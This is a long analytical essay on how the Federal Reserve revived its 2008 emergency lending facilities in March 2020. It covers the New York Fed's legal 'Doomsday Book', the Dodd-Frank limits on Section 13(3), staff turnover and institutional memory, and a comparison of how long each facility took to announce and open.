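No public source shows which of these documents the lawyers used in March 2020. The New York Fed released versions 4.1 and 5.0 of its Doomsday Book to Kuvvet, a finance professor, in June 2022, but withheld other documents under the exemption for privileged material. *The New York Federal Reserve's "Doomsday Book" Has Been (Partially) Revealed* (2024) compares the 122 released pages, which are mostly lists of documents with comments, to an annotated bibliography. Its author followed up with more than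 120 requests. Most failed because the documents belonged to the New York Fed, which isn't legally subject to the Freedom of Information Act. Others, including one for a 1975 memo on emergency lending, failed because of attorney-client privilege.

Testifying in court in 2014 about the 2008 crisis, Geithner said that he kept the book in his office and that "we did occasionally go back and consult it". The closest evidence for 2020 is a statement by Boyarchenko and colleagues that the new CPFF drew on legal blueprints from 2008. This is good evidence that lawyers reused earlier work, but it doesn't mention the book, so we can only infer that they opened the 2012 version or a later one. The inference is reasonable for the CPFF and the PDCF, since the contracts were in the book and the structures hardly changed, but weaker for any particular legal opinion.

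The editor of version 5.0 wrote that the 2008 crisis and the 2010 legislation had made most of the older opinions on emergency lending obsolete, and extended the warning about misleading memos to those written between 1992 and 2010.

### Section 13(3) before and after 2010

In 2008 the Federal Reserve could lend under Section 13(3) to any "individual, partnership, or corporation", including a single failing company. It used this power to rescue the insurer AIG and to finance a company called Maiden Lane that took over assets from Bear Stearns. Public anger over these rescues led Congress to amend the section in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The Federal Reserve adopted detailed rules under the Act in November 2015.

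| Requirement | In the 2008 crisis | Under the 2010 Act and the 2015 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible borrowers | Any person or firm, even one alone | Programmes with "broad-based eligibility", open to at least five borrowers |
| Approval | Five governors, or all those available in an emergency | The same, plus the Treasury Secretary's prior approval |
| Solvency | No explicit ban on insolvent borrowers | Insolvent borrowers excluded |
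| Security | Enough to satisfy the Reserve Bank | The same, and enough to protect taxpayers from losses |
| Disclosure | Reports to Congress from October 2008 | A report within seven days and updates every 30 days. Borrowers' names a year after the facility's authorisation ends |

The condition on eligibility did the most to determine which templates could be reused. A programme no longer qualifies if its purpose is to help a single company avoid bankruptcy or to take assets off that company's balance sheet. The AIG and Maiden Lane folders in version 5.0 are therefore mainly of historical interest, however complete their contracts are. The CPFF and PDCF folders remained useful because those facilities had always served a whole market.

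The solvency condition could have slowed the facilities, since examining every borrower's accounts takes time. The 2015 rule avoids this by letting a Reserve Bank rely on a written certification from the borrower. The rule treats a firm as insolvent if it is in bankruptcy or has generally failed to pay its undisputed debts over the previous 90 days. This test will miss some firms that still pay their bills but owe more than their assets are worth.

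The rule also required backstop pricing, meaning rates above those in normal markets but low enough to help in a crisis. Anyone drafting a 2020 term sheet could start from a 2008 price, but had to be able to defend it under the rule, which didn't exist in 2008.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the Federal Reserve, but it also settled some legal questions from 2008. The Fed's lawyers had then had to argue carefully that its power to make loans covered programmes that in effect bought assets. The New York Fed concluded that Dodd-Frank had ratified this reasoning by keeping such programmes legal if they were broad-based. In 2020 its lawyers could therefore rely on the statute instead of arguing the point from older memos, as their predecessors had.

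### How the CPFF gained approval in March 2020

The CPFF needed the agreement of the Board and the Treasury, and it also needed money from the Treasury. Under the law and the published terms, approval involved these steps:

1. **Evidence.** The New York Fed had to show that issuers could not get adequate credit elsewhere. The 2015 rule allows evidence about the market as a whole, so the bank did not have to investigate each issuer.
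2. **The Board's vote.** At least five governors had to find the circumstances "unusual and exigent" and vote for the facility. The Board has seven seats, but two were vacant in March 2020, so all five governors had to agree. If one had been unavailable, the Board could have used the emergency procedure of 2001.
3. **The Treasury Secretary's approval.** This step did not exist in 2008. The announcement of 17 March records the approval.
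4. **Loss protection.** The Treasury committed its $10 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund.
5. **Publication.** The Federal Reserve published the terms, but the company that would buy the paper still needed its contracts, managers and registered issuers.
6. **Reporting.** The Board had seven days from authorising the facility to send Congress its justification, the terms and the expected cost to taxpayers. It then had to update Congress every 30 days.

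The lawyers could adapt the 2006 templates for the early steps, but the templates were written before the Treasury had a veto. A lawyer who copied the old Board resolution without checking the law would have left out the Treasury Secretary's approval. The editor's warnings were presumably meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

Congress created the Exchange Stabilization Fund in 1934 to stabilise the dollar's exchange rate, but the law lets the Treasury Secretary, with the President's approval, use it to deal in gold, foreign currency and "other instruments of credit and securities". That wording is broad enough to cover an investment in a company that buys commercial paper. The Treasury could therefore provide the $10 billion without waiting for Congress to approve new money.

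Dodd-Frank does not say that the Treasury must cover losses. The PDCF, with its secured loans, went without such protection in 2020, but the CPFF bought mostly unsecured notes. The Board's lawyers had relied on the surcharge to make these purchases secure enough in 2008. The Treasury's equity probably served the same legal purpose in 2020, and the stricter wording about taxpayers made it more useful. (Taxpayers would still have borne any loss on the $10 billion, through the Treasury instead of the Federal Reserve.)

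The fund was not large enough to support every facility the Federal Reserve might want. By 23 March the Treasury had promised $50 billion from it: $10 billion each for the CPFF and the MMLF, and $30 billion for the corporate bond and asset-backed securities programmes. Four days later Congress passed the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law that provided at least $454 billion to support Federal Reserve lending. The first facilities could go ahead before Congress acted because the fund already existed.

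### The guarantee that the Treasury could not repeat

In March 2020 the Treasury could not reuse one of the best-known responses of 2008, a guarantee for money market funds. It had announced the guarantee on 19 September 2008, three days after a large fund, the Reserve Primary Fund, said its shares were worth less than a dollar. The Treasury offered up to $50 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund to protect investors in funds that paid a fee to join. If a participating fund failed, investors would get back the full amount they had held in it on 19 September, but money invested later was not protected.

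The AMLF and the MMLF help a fund raise cash for investors who are leaving, whereas a guarantee gives investors less reason to leave. The Treasury ran its guarantee programme for a year and never had to pay a claim.

Congress disliked the use of a currency fund to guarantee money market funds. Section 131 of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, which became law on 3 October 2008, prohibited the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund for any future guarantee of this kind. The existing programme could continue, but the Treasury could no longer reuse its terms and contracts for a new one on its own authority.

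The prohibition was still in force when investors began to leave prime funds on 6 March 2020. The Treasury could nevertheless use the Exchange Stabilization Fund to protect the Boston Fed against losses on MMLF loans, because that was not a guarantee to the funds' investors. The economic effects of the two arrangements overlapped, since both put public money behind the funds' assets, but the law barred only the guarantee.

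Section 4015 of the CARES Act suspended the prohibition on 27 March, three weeks after the outflows began and four days after the MMLF opened. The suspension lasted until 31 December 2020, and any guarantee had to end by then. A guarantee could cover no more than an investor's balance on the day before its announcement, which had been the main limit in the 2008 programme too. The Treasury never used this authority. By 27 March the MMLF was lending and the run was nearly over, so it is hard to know whether the prohibition did any harm. But the episode shows that an institution can have detailed terms and recent experience and still need a new law before it can act.

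### The dispute over discretion and secrecy

Kuvvet's main charge is that the New York Fed relies on a broad view of its own powers. A Reserve Bank has the powers Congress lists and the "incidental" powers it needs to carry them out. The Board's lawyers have traditionally read the incidental powers narrowly, following court cases from before the New Deal of the 1930s. The New York Fed's lawyers prefer a 1995 Supreme Court decision, *NationsBank v. Variable Annuity Life Insurance Company*, which read national banks' powers more broadly. Kuvvet argues that in a crisis the Board hesitates at first and then gives way.

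The New York Fed's comments support much of this. The editor of the 2006 version summed up the opinions on powers by saying that a Reserve Bank's powers are "far greater than is commonly supposed". One opinion held that the Board could authorise a Reserve Bank in advance to lend at its own discretion, without telling the public. Another extended Section 13(3) to municipalities. Kuvvet also objects that the book never defines how abnormal conditions must be to count as exigent.

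But the Board did not always accept New York's legal arguments. In 2008 its lawyers adopted reasoning close to New York's to justify lending Treasury securities to dealers, but they rejected New York's claim that Reserve Banks could issue guarantees and had not changed their minds by 2012. Kuvvet's account of the law is not fully reliable. The *NationsBank* decision was about whether national banks could sell annuities, but he describes it as a bankruptcy case about a repurchase agreement. Dodd-Frank rules out programmes designed for a single company, but it does not cap lending to any one institution, as he says it does.

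Some of the discretion Kuvvet criticises had also narrowed before he wrote. Since 2010 the Board has needed the Treasury's approval and has had to report each authorisation within a week, so it could no longer give a Reserve Bank secret permission in advance without at least informing senior members of Congress. On municipalities, the opinion he thinks the public might reject had become open policy by 2020, when the Federal Reserve accepted municipal paper in the CPFF and set up a separate facility with CARES Act money. His objection still applies to the years before that, because Congress and the public could not challenge a legal interpretation they had never seen.

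The New York Fed fought to keep the book confidential during a lawsuit over AIG, in which former shareholders argued that the government had no authority to take 79.9 percent of the company. This is understandable, because lawyers are more likely to write down the weak points in their own position if an opponent will never read them, and the editor's comments are often frank. The editor describes one old agreement as "of dubious legal authority".

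That argument is stronger for advice about a particular borrower than for a general reading of the Federal Reserve Act. *The New York Federal Reserve's "Doomsday Book" Has Been (Partially) Revealed* makes this distinction and proposes a time limit on attorney-client privilege, like the 25-year limit that Congress set in 2016 for internal deliberations. One of the memos its author could not obtain, written in 1978, was about whether the Federal Reserve could pay interest on bank reserves, a question Congress has since settled by law.

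Baxter argues for preparation in an interview that Kuvvet quotes. He says that after the 1987 stock market crash, the near-failure of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and the attacks of September 2001, Federal Reserve staff wrote down what they had done and then rehearsed possible responses in "war games". Baxter helped write the book, so he is not a neutral judge of its value, but earlier legal work does seem to have helped within hours on the Bear Stearns loan.

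Very little of his argument depends on secrecy. Officials can settle questions of authority before a crisis and publish their conclusions, while keeping advice about individual firms private. The CPFF term sheet, the clearest case of reuse in 2020, came from a document the New York Fed had posted on its website in October 2008.

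## How did staff experience survive for twelve years?

To reuse a crisis facility, staff need more than the old term sheet. They also need to know which firms to call, how the cash moves and what went wrong last time. This knowledge is part of an institution's memory, which is the know-how that remains in its records, routines and staff after the event that taught it. By March 2020 the Federal Reserve still had some of the people who had worked through 2008, but several of the most senior had left. Its written record was better preserved. It is hard to know how much staff relied on the veterans or the records in the week of 16 March, because the evidence is mostly career dates, acknowledgements and a few interviews.

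### Who was there both times

Eric Rosengren became president of the Boston Fed in 2007 and still held the post in 2020, so he oversaw both the AMLF and the MMLF. He also co-wrote a 2013 evaluation of the AMLF, *How Effective Were the Federal Reserve Emergency Liquidity Facilities?*, with Burcu Duygan-Bump, Patrick Parkinson and two others. Duygan-Bump later wrote about the 2020 response with Clarida and Scotti. But other staff checked the spreadsheets of commercial paper, and it is unclear how many of those who did so in 2020 had also done it in 2008.

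Lorie Logan is the best-documented case in New York. On 1 January 2020, eleven weeks before the facilities returned, she became manager of the System Open Market Account, the Federal Reserve's main portfolio of securities. According to the bank's announcement, carried in CUInsight's *New York Fed names new senior leaders for Markets and Financial Services*, she had worked there for more than twenty years and had "played a prominent role" in the crisis-era policies. She had also written a history of the 2008 lending programmes with Parkinson and William Nelson, and it circulated in 2018. But her job in 2020 was to carry out monetary policy, so her appointment doesn't show that she ran any of the three facilities.

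Dina Marchioni, Tobias Adrian and Karin Kimbrough published the New York Fed's evaluation of the first CPFF in 2011. Boyarchenko and colleagues thank Marchioni for "substantial comments and contributions" to their article on the 2020 version. The acknowledgment is good evidence that she still knew the subject, but weaker evidence that she helped run the 2020 facility. Adrian had moved to the International Monetary Fund by then.

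Turnover was much higher at the top of the Markets Group, the part of the New York Fed that trades with dealers. William Dudley headed it from 2007 to 2009 and Brian Sack from 2009 to 2012, according to the Yale Program on Financial Stability's interviews with each of them (2022). Simon Potter succeeded Sack and left in 2019. Dudley became president of the New York Fed in 2009 and left in 2018. None of the three still worked there when the facilities came back.

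Potter describes what such people take with them in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2022). In 2008, he says, staff worked around the clock for about four weeks, and many slept in the building or in hotels. They were given problems and a lot of freedom in how to solve them. He thinks it helped to have colleagues who had been through chaos before, such as Terry Checki, who had worked on emerging-market crises and knew that a crisis would feel frightening at times. Checki's experience came from a different kind of crisis, so some of what helped in 2008 had little to do with the details of any one facility.

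Organisations can also lose knowledge when nobody leaves. In the mid-1990s the New York Fed moved its research economists out of departments such as markets and bank supervision and into one research group. Potter thinks the economists then lost touch with how financial institutions were changing, and that this was one reason the bank was slow to see the 2008 crisis coming.

### The departures of 2019

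On 28 May 2019 the New York Fed (2019) announced that Potter and Richard Dzina, who headed its Financial Services Group, would step down four days later, and named interim replacements for both. Potter and Dzina had almost 50 years of experience at the bank between them (American Banker, *N.Y. Fed loses top officers in rare double exit*).

The bank's statement said that the two men were stepping down, but Bloomberg's *Abrupt Ousters, Public Missteps Sink Morale Inside New York Fed* reported that the bank's president, John Williams, had "abruptly relieved" both of their roles, and that the news shook staff and damaged morale. Business Recorder's *New York Fed to divide key markets role into two jobs*, which covered the decision to split Potter's job, reported that neither man commented on the reasons for his departure.

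On 17 September 2019, something went wrong when the New York Fed tried to lend cash to dealers during a squeeze in the repo market. Potter had left three and a half months earlier, but the timing gives critics of the departures only weak evidence that losing him caused the failure. He told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that his staff had practised repo operations while he was there, and staff who took part presumably still worked at the bank. Potter has an obvious interest in the question, though, and he says several times in the interview that he is biased.

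His career suggests that losing him did limited harm to the three facilities. In 2008 he was a research economist leading a team that studied whether banks had enough capital, and he says he was not involved in creating the CPFF. The bank did lose someone who had run its market operations for seven years and had worked through a crisis. The PDCF and the MMLF opened within days in March 2020 without him, though we can't know whether the week would have gone better if he had stayed.

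### Records that outlived the staff

After the 2008 crisis, James McAndrews, then co-head of research at the New York Fed, ran a project to document the emergency facilities. Economists, market staff and bank supervisors wrote papers on how each one worked and why officials had designed it that way. Potter calls the papers "a great resource" and says he went back to them in March and April 2020 to work out what the Federal Reserve would do.

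By then he worked in the private sector, so the most direct testimony that anyone used these papers in the 2020 crisis comes from an outsider. Serving staff had the same papers and good reason to read them, but the New York Fed doesn't say in its account of the new CPFF which documents they used.

The evaluations gave the reasons behind the design, which the term sheets did not. The 2011 article on the CPFF attributed the facility's success to its ease of use, its adherence to existing market conventions, its openness to many issuers, its limits on credit risk, its careful pricing and its quick start. Someone revising the terms in 2020 could use this list to decide which features to protect. For instance, a drafter who knew that the facility worked partly because it followed market conventions would hesitate to replace the commercial paper dealers with a new system for issuers.

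Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), also pressed the Federal Reserve to keep better records. In 2011 GAO's *Federal Reserve System* made seven recommendations on choosing outside firms without competition, conflicts of interest, lending risks and documenting decisions about emergency programmes. The Board agreed that the recommendations would help in future crises and promised to "strongly consider" how to respond. The legal files were kept in a separate archive, the Doomsday Book, and the 2008 terms and answers to issuers' questions were public.

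Researchers outside the Federal Reserve also kept records. The Yale Program on Financial Stability publishes case studies of crisis measures for officials who may need to repeat them. One draft of its study of the 2008 PDCF is dated 14 March 2020, three days before the Federal Reserve announced the new PDCF. Most of the work was probably two years old by then, since the published version, *Primary Dealer Credit Facility* (Yang 2018), has an original date of 3 April 2018 and a revision date of 10 October 2020. Someone at Yale may nevertheless have been preparing the study for immediate use. There is no sign that anyone at the Federal Reserve used it, and staff there had the original documents anyway.

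Yale interviewed Dudley, Sack and Potter in July 2020 or later, too late to help with the pandemic response. The interviews may help in the next crisis, and so may the ten articles on the 2020 programmes that the New York Fed (2022) published in a special issue of its research journal. The articles continue the habit of writing things down that produced the 2011 evaluation. Antoine Martin, who co-wrote the article on the PDCF, was already publishing on the Federal Reserve's crisis policies in September 2008.

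Written material can also mislead people who lack experience. In October 2008, economists at the Minneapolis Fed published a paper called *Facts and Myths about the Financial Crisis of 2008*. In Potter's view, they didn't know which data to look at, so they concluded that almost nothing was wrong. He advises against listening during a crisis to people who have stayed out of the debate, because they will take too long to catch up. That rule could exclude people who notice what insiders have missed, and Potter himself says later in the interview that officials should seek a wide range of opinions.

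### Practice between crises

Some knowledge survived because staff used it every day. The New York Fed already traded with the primary dealers and used the tri-party repo system, so when it created the first PDCF in 2008, it mainly had to extend a new kind of loan to firms it knew. Potter calls this "an operational trick". It worked again in 2020 because staff had kept working with the dealers and the clearing arrangements.

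The CPFF had no such daily counterpart. Its first version stopped buying commercial paper in February 2010, and for ten years the New York Fed didn't run a company that bought short-term debt from hundreds of issuers. The CPFF was also the slowest of the three to open in 2020. This fits the idea that skills fade when people stop using them, but setting up the company and registering issuers would have taken time even if the whole 2008 team had still been there.

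The New York Fed ran large tests in those years, but the best-documented ones were meant to prepare for higher interest rates, not for emergency lending to companies or dealers. They used a facility the bank had developed through which money market funds could lend it cash overnight at a fixed rate. Late in 2014 the bank lowered that rate from 5 basis points to 3 and then raised it to 7 and 10, to see whether market rates would follow. Potter says market rates rose by about as much as the facility's rate did, which gave staff confidence that the method would work. The tests also exercised systems and relationships that a crisis would need.

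Potter told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that "we should have done more of it", referring to readiness for a crisis. He thinks a central bank should be able to lend as soon as it announces a facility. Kim Schoenholtz, an economist at New York University, told the Richmond Fed (2020) that in March 2020 the Federal Reserve had revived "almost instantaneously" tools that it had taken years to develop. But Potter, who knew what had to happen behind the announcements, thought that week in March looked "incredibly messy".

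Potter gives a reason why institutions practise too little. If an emergency loan goes to the wrong account, the person in charge of the operation takes the blame, while whoever refused permission for a rehearsal goes unnoticed. A realistic rehearsal must also involve private firms, which raises the problem of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the losses. Dealers that take part in a test of emergency loans may conclude that they can hold less cash. He replies that everyone already expects the central bank to act in a bad enough crisis, so refusing to practise only makes it act badly. His reply is convincing for measures the Federal Reserve has already used in public, but less convincing for new kinds of support. Dealers had seen the PDCF in 2008, so they already knew it might return.

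### The same outside firms

The New York Fed also relied on knowledge that contractors had kept. PIMCO and State Street did the same jobs for the second CPFF as they had for the first. Each already had the systems and some record of how the facility worked, so the New York Fed did not have to explain everything again. It is unclear whether the same employees worked on both. If they did not, the firms may have kept little knowledge beyond what was in their files.

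The New York Fed used outside firms to support five of the six lending facilities it ran during the pandemic, and chose some of them without competition, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's report *Following Established Processes Helped FRB New York and the Board Reduce Risks* (2023). Picking a familiar firm directly saves time but makes it harder to know whether the price is fair or whether another firm would have had fewer conflicts of interest. For example, an asset manager that buys commercial paper for the central bank may also hold the same companies' paper for its other clients.

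GAO had asked for stronger rules on these points in 2011. The Federal Reserve OIG examined ten contracts with five firms and found that the New York Fed had generally followed its established process for choosing the firms, even under the pressure of 2020. This suggests that at least some of the administrative lessons had survived.

BlackRock, the largest asset manager, helped the Federal Reserve with the new corporate bond facilities. Potter defends this by asking who else could have set them up so quickly. He may well be right, but his answer also shows how dependent the Federal Reserve had become on BlackRock. If only one firm can do a job in time, some of the experience the central bank relies on belongs to a company with its own interests.

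### How fast organisations forget

Economists and management researchers have tried to measure how quickly unused knowledge disappears. The best-known study is *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990) by Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple. It uses monthly records from more than a dozen American shipyards that built Liberty ships, which were standard cargo vessels, during the Second World War. Because the yards built nearly identical ships, the researchers could see how output per worker changed with experience.

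Earlier studies had usually measured experience by the total number of units a factory had ever produced, which assumes that it forgets nothing. Argote and colleagues let experience fade:

*knowledge this month = λ × knowledge last month + output this month*

If λ is 1, the yard keeps everything it has learned, while at 0.75 it loses a quarter of its knowledge each month and has to replace it through new production. The researchers estimated λ together with the effects of labour and capital, and found that about 0.75 fitted the data. At that rate, a yard that stopped work for a year would keep about 3 percent of what it knew (0.75 to the twelfth power). Worker turnover did not explain the loss. Yards that started later were more productive from the beginning, so they had learned something from the earlier ones, but once they were running they gained little from what other yards were learning.

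Later studies found slower forgetting. Peter Thompson re-examined the same shipyards in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) and estimated that a yard lost roughly 4 to 6 percent of its knowledge a month, which would leave about half to three-fifths after a year. C. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) examined Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner and found a loss of about 39 percent a year, close to the lower end of Thompson's range. The estimates depend heavily on the data and the method, but all three studies found that experience fades when production slows.

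These rates don't apply directly to the Federal Reserve. Even at a loss of 4 percent a month, less than 1 percent of the original knowledge would be left after twelve years, yet the Federal Reserve could still reissue a facility with almost the same structure. The shipyard studies measure skill at making the same thing repeatedly, while much of what the Federal Reserve needed was in contracts and term sheets, which don't fade in the same way. The Federal Reserve also had little repetition to learn from, since it had run each facility only once.

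The late-starting shipyards are a closer comparison. They began with designs and methods that others had worked out and did better from the start, much as the 2020 CPFF began with terms that had taken officials an extra week to work out in 2008. What a yard learned from its own daily work was harder to pass on. If the same is true of central banks, documents would help most with designing a facility and least with running it smoothly in its first week. This fits Potter's complaint about the gap between announcing a facility and being able to use it, but the Federal Reserve has too few cases to test the idea.

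### What a checklist adds to experience

A medical experiment gives some evidence that even experienced people need written instructions. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Alexander Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals through a total of 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest, severe bleeding and a dangerous allergic reaction. Each team handled a randomly assigned half of its emergencies with a checklist for that kind of crisis and the other half from memory. The researchers counted the critical steps each team missed.

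The teams missed 23 percent of the steps when working from memory and 6 percent when using the checklists. Every team did better with the checklists. The difference remained about as large after the researchers adjusted for the hospital, the type of emergency, and any effect of practice or fatigue during the day. Differences in skill between teams can't explain the result, because each team worked under both conditions.

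The trial used mannequins, so it measured whether teams followed the right steps rather than whether patients survived. The teams also knew whether they had a checklist, and may have tried harder when they did. Results in real hospitals can be weaker. David Urbach and colleagues, in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), found that the death rate at 101 hospitals was 0.71 percent before they adopted a checklist for routine operations and 0.65 percent after, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Routine checklists have a different purpose from crisis checklists, but the study shows that introducing a document doesn't guarantee that people use it well.

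The evidence is even more indirect for central banks. Doctors largely agree on what to do when a patient's heart stops, and they have minutes to do it. Officials in March 2020 had days, had to negotiate with the Treasury, and could not be sure which measures would work. A checklist would probably have helped most with tasks that have a known right answer, such as comparing a new term sheet with the final version of the old one. That comparison might have caught the CPFF's missing rule on inactive asset-backed programmes, if the omission was an accident.

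A checklist based on the 2008 facility would have helped less with the MMLF's asset list, because it would have reproduced the earlier facility's narrow list. It would have been more useful to tell staff to look up what money market funds currently held before deciding which assets to accept.

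## How much faster was the response in 2020?

In 2020, the Federal Reserve took longer than in 2008 to open each of the three revived facilities after announcing it. The CPFF made its first purchase after 28 days instead of 20, the money fund facility opened after five days instead of three, and the PDCF opened after three days instead of one. The Fed saved time before the announcements, when officials decide what kind of facility to create and on what terms. In 2008, officials had to invent each design during the crisis and needed months to assemble the set that their successors announced in about a week.

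### How officials built the 2008 versions

The Federal Reserve's crisis preparations before 2008 were not much help when lenders ran from many firms at once, most of which were not banks. *Novel Lender of Last Resort Programs* (Logan, Nelson and Parkinson, 2018) describes a plan based on the 1984 failure of Continental Illinois, a large bank whose depositors ran. The plan assumed that one bank would need tens of billions of dollars from the discount window. Staff also kept a "crisis binder" of dire scenarios, possible responses and summaries of the available tools.

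Early in March 2008, Fed staff wanted to lend to securities dealers against risky collateral. They had no legal agreements for such loans, no policy on which firms should qualify, and no system for pricing the loans, paying out the money or keeping the accounts. They chose the primary dealers because the New York Fed already had contracts and payment arrangements with them, although it had stressed for years that primary dealer status was not a seal of approval. Some officials also doubted whether lending to dealers was fair, since dealers had not accepted the strict regulation that banks accept in return for access to the discount window.

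On 11 March 2008 the Federal Reserve announced the Term Securities Lending Facility, which would lend dealers Treasury securities in exchange for assets that were harder to sell. Bear Stearns nearly failed before staff could get it running. The Fed then announced the Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF) on Sunday 16 March and opened it the next day, ten days before the securities facility. The clearing banks valued the collateral, since the Fed would have needed much longer to build its own system. Logan and colleagues call the arrangement "a kludge", but it could open in a day because most of its parts were already in daily use.

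The money fund facility required more new design work. After Lehman failed on 15 September, Donald Kohn, the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, asked staff for ways to lend to the funds. Fund managers told staff that some funds had no authority to borrow, and that others feared investors would panic if they learned of a loan. When Kohn heard this, he sent staff back to their offices until they had a programme that would work. They then proposed lending to banks instead. The New York Fed was already stretched, so the Boston Fed offered to run the facility. It knew the fund industry well and could make nearly all the loans through its discount window. The Fed announced the facility, called the AMLF, on Friday 19 September and opened it the following Monday.

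The CPFF was harder to build because it could not use the discount window. Officials had concluded well before the end of September that the commercial paper market needed a backstop, but they did not announce one until 7 October. The most contentious question was how to secure the New York Fed's loans to the company that would buy the paper. Officials hoped to give the company capital from the $700 billion rescue fund that Congress approved on 3 October, but used fees and the surcharge instead. They also had to set up the company and its systems. It bought its first paper on 27 October.

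### The intervals

The table includes a fourth revived facility, the Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility (TALF), which lent to investors who bought securities backed by consumer and business loans. The 2008 dates come from Logan and colleagues and the 2020 dates from the New York Fed's articles on each facility. The table counts from 6 March in 2020, when investors began to leave prime funds, and from Lehman's bankruptcy in 2008. The 2008 count for the PDCF instead starts from the emergency loan to Bear Stearns on 14 March.

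| Facility | Start of stress | Announcement | Opening | Days from stress to announcement | Days from announcement to opening | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PDCF, 2008** | 14 March | 16 March | 17 March | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **PDCF, 2020** | 6 March | 17 March | 20 March | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| **AMLF, 2008** | 15 September | 19 September | 22 September | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| **MMLF, 2020** | 6 March | 18 March | 23 March | 12 | 5 | 17 |
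| **CPFF, 2008** | 15 September | 7 October | 27 October | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| **CPFF, 2020** | 6 March | 17 March | 14 April | 11 | 28 | 39 |
| **TALF, 2008–09** | 15 September | 25 November | 25 March 2009 | 71 | 120 | 191 |
| **TALF, 2020** | 6 March | 23 March | 17 June | 17 | 86 | 103 |

(The published accounts contain some slips. Martin and McLaughlin put Lehman's bankruptcy in October 2008. The summary of the article by Anadu and colleagues dates the MMLF to 20 March 2020, while their main text and the Federal Reserve's announcement give 18 March.)

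The PDCF and the money fund facility both took longer in 2020, first to be announced and then to open. The differences in opening time are small and partly reflect weekends. In 2008, the AMLF opened three days after its announcement, but those days included a weekend, so the wait was one business day. In 2020, the MMLF opened on the third business day after a late-night announcement. The difference before the announcement is larger. The Federal Reserve had a complete model for the money fund facility in 2020 and still announced it 12 days after the run began, three times as long as in 2008.

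In 2020 the Federal Reserve announced the CPFF 11 days after the stress began, compared with 22 days in 2008, when the announcement did not yet include a price. But it then took longer to start buying than it had in 2008, so the first purchase came only three days sooner after the start of the stress.

Boyarchenko and colleagues do not explain why the CPFF took four weeks to open. The New York Fed was preparing several other facilities at the same time, many of its staff had just started working from home, and the Fed revised the price and the list of eligible issuers six days after the announcement. The Fed may also have felt less pressure to hurry, since short-term borrowing costs had already begun to fall.

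### When the clock starts

The intervals in the table depend heavily on the date chosen for the start of the stress, and other dates are defensible. In 2020 the start could be several days later than 6 March, since the outflows began slowly and then accelerated. *United States* (Mott 2022), a case study of the new PDCF, notes that the Federal Reserve expanded its open market operations on 12 March, when trading in Treasury securities was already under strain. The Fed announced the CPFF and the PDCF five days after that date and the MMLF six days after it. The AMLF, at four days, would still have been quicker. For the MMLF to match it, the stress in 2020 would have to start on 14 March or later, at least eight days after the outflows began.

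The 2008 response looks much slower if the count starts from an earlier date. Investors began to avoid asset-backed commercial paper in the late summer of 2007, more than a year before the CPFF. Funding for dealers had been deteriorating since late 2007, so the PDCF took several months if measured from then rather than from the Bear Stearns loan. Counted from these earlier dates, the 2020 response was faster for every facility.

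The CPFF's faster announcement in 2020 is the most robust of these results. The 2008 announcement, on 7 October, was as fast as the 11 days of 2020 only if the stress began on 26 September or later, and by then officials had probably already decided that the market needed help. They spent the time until the announcement working out how to provide it, whereas in 2020 they could start from a finished design.

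The Federal Reserve also announced the full set of facilities much faster in 2020. In 2008 it announced the first of the three, the PDCF, on 16 March and the last, the CPFF, on 7 October, 205 days later. In 2020 it announced all three in less than 37 hours. With the TALF included, the announcements spanned 254 days in 2008 and six days in 2020.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of preparation, because the 2008 crisis came in stages. Officials had little reason to create a money fund facility in March 2008, when the funds were not yet suffering a run. A fairer count starts with Lehman's failure, when the PDCF was already open. The Fed announced the other two facilities within 22 days of the failure. In 2020, it announced all three within 12 days of the start of the run. All three were open after 42 days in 2008 and after 39 in 2020. The Fed was therefore about ten days faster to announce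 the facilities in 2020, but only three days faster to open them.

### The facilities that were new in 2020

The Federal Reserve also created several emergency facilities in 2020 that had no 2008 precedent. If a precedent makes a facility much quicker to open, the new ones should have taken longer. *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19* (Labonte 2021), a briefing for Congress, divides the programmes into two waves. The first, for short-term markets, opened between 20 March and 14 April and consisted entirely of revived facilities. The second, for longer-term credit, opened between 16 April and 4 September, and all of its facilities were new except the TALF.

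| Facility | 2008 model? | Announcement | Opening | Days | Separate company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PDCF** | Yes | 17 March | 20 March | 3 | No |
| **MMLF** | Yes | 18 March | 23 March | 5 | No |
| **Paycheck Protection Program Liquidity Facility** | No | 9 April | 16 April | 7 | No |
| **CPFF** | Yes | 17 March | 14 April | 28 | Yes |
| **Municipal Liquidity Facility** | No | 9 April | 26 May | 47 | Yes |
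| **Secondary Market Corporate Credit Facility** | No | 23 March | 12 May | 50 | Yes |
| **TALF** | Yes | 23 March | 17 June | 86 | Yes |
| **Main Street Lending Program** | No | 9 April | 6 July | 88 | Yes |
| **Primary Market Corporate Credit Facility** | No | 23 March | 29 June | 98 | Yes |

The revived facilities generally opened faster than the new ones, but the type of operation explains the order of opening better than whether a facility had a 2008 model. The three that opened within a week all made loans to banks or dealers through arrangements the Reserve Banks already used. The other six worked through a separate company and took at least four weeks. The pattern was the same in 2008, when the PDCF and the AMLF opened within three days and the CPFF took 20 days.

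The Paycheck Protection facility is the clearest example of a new programme that opened quickly. It opened in a week, although nothing like it had existed in 2008. Congress had created the Paycheck Protection Program in the CARES Act to let banks make forgivable loans to small businesses, and the Federal Reserve lent to the banks against those loans. The Small Business Administration fully guaranteed the loans, so staff did not have to judge the credit of thousands of small firms. The Reserve Banks also already knew how to lend to banks against collateral.

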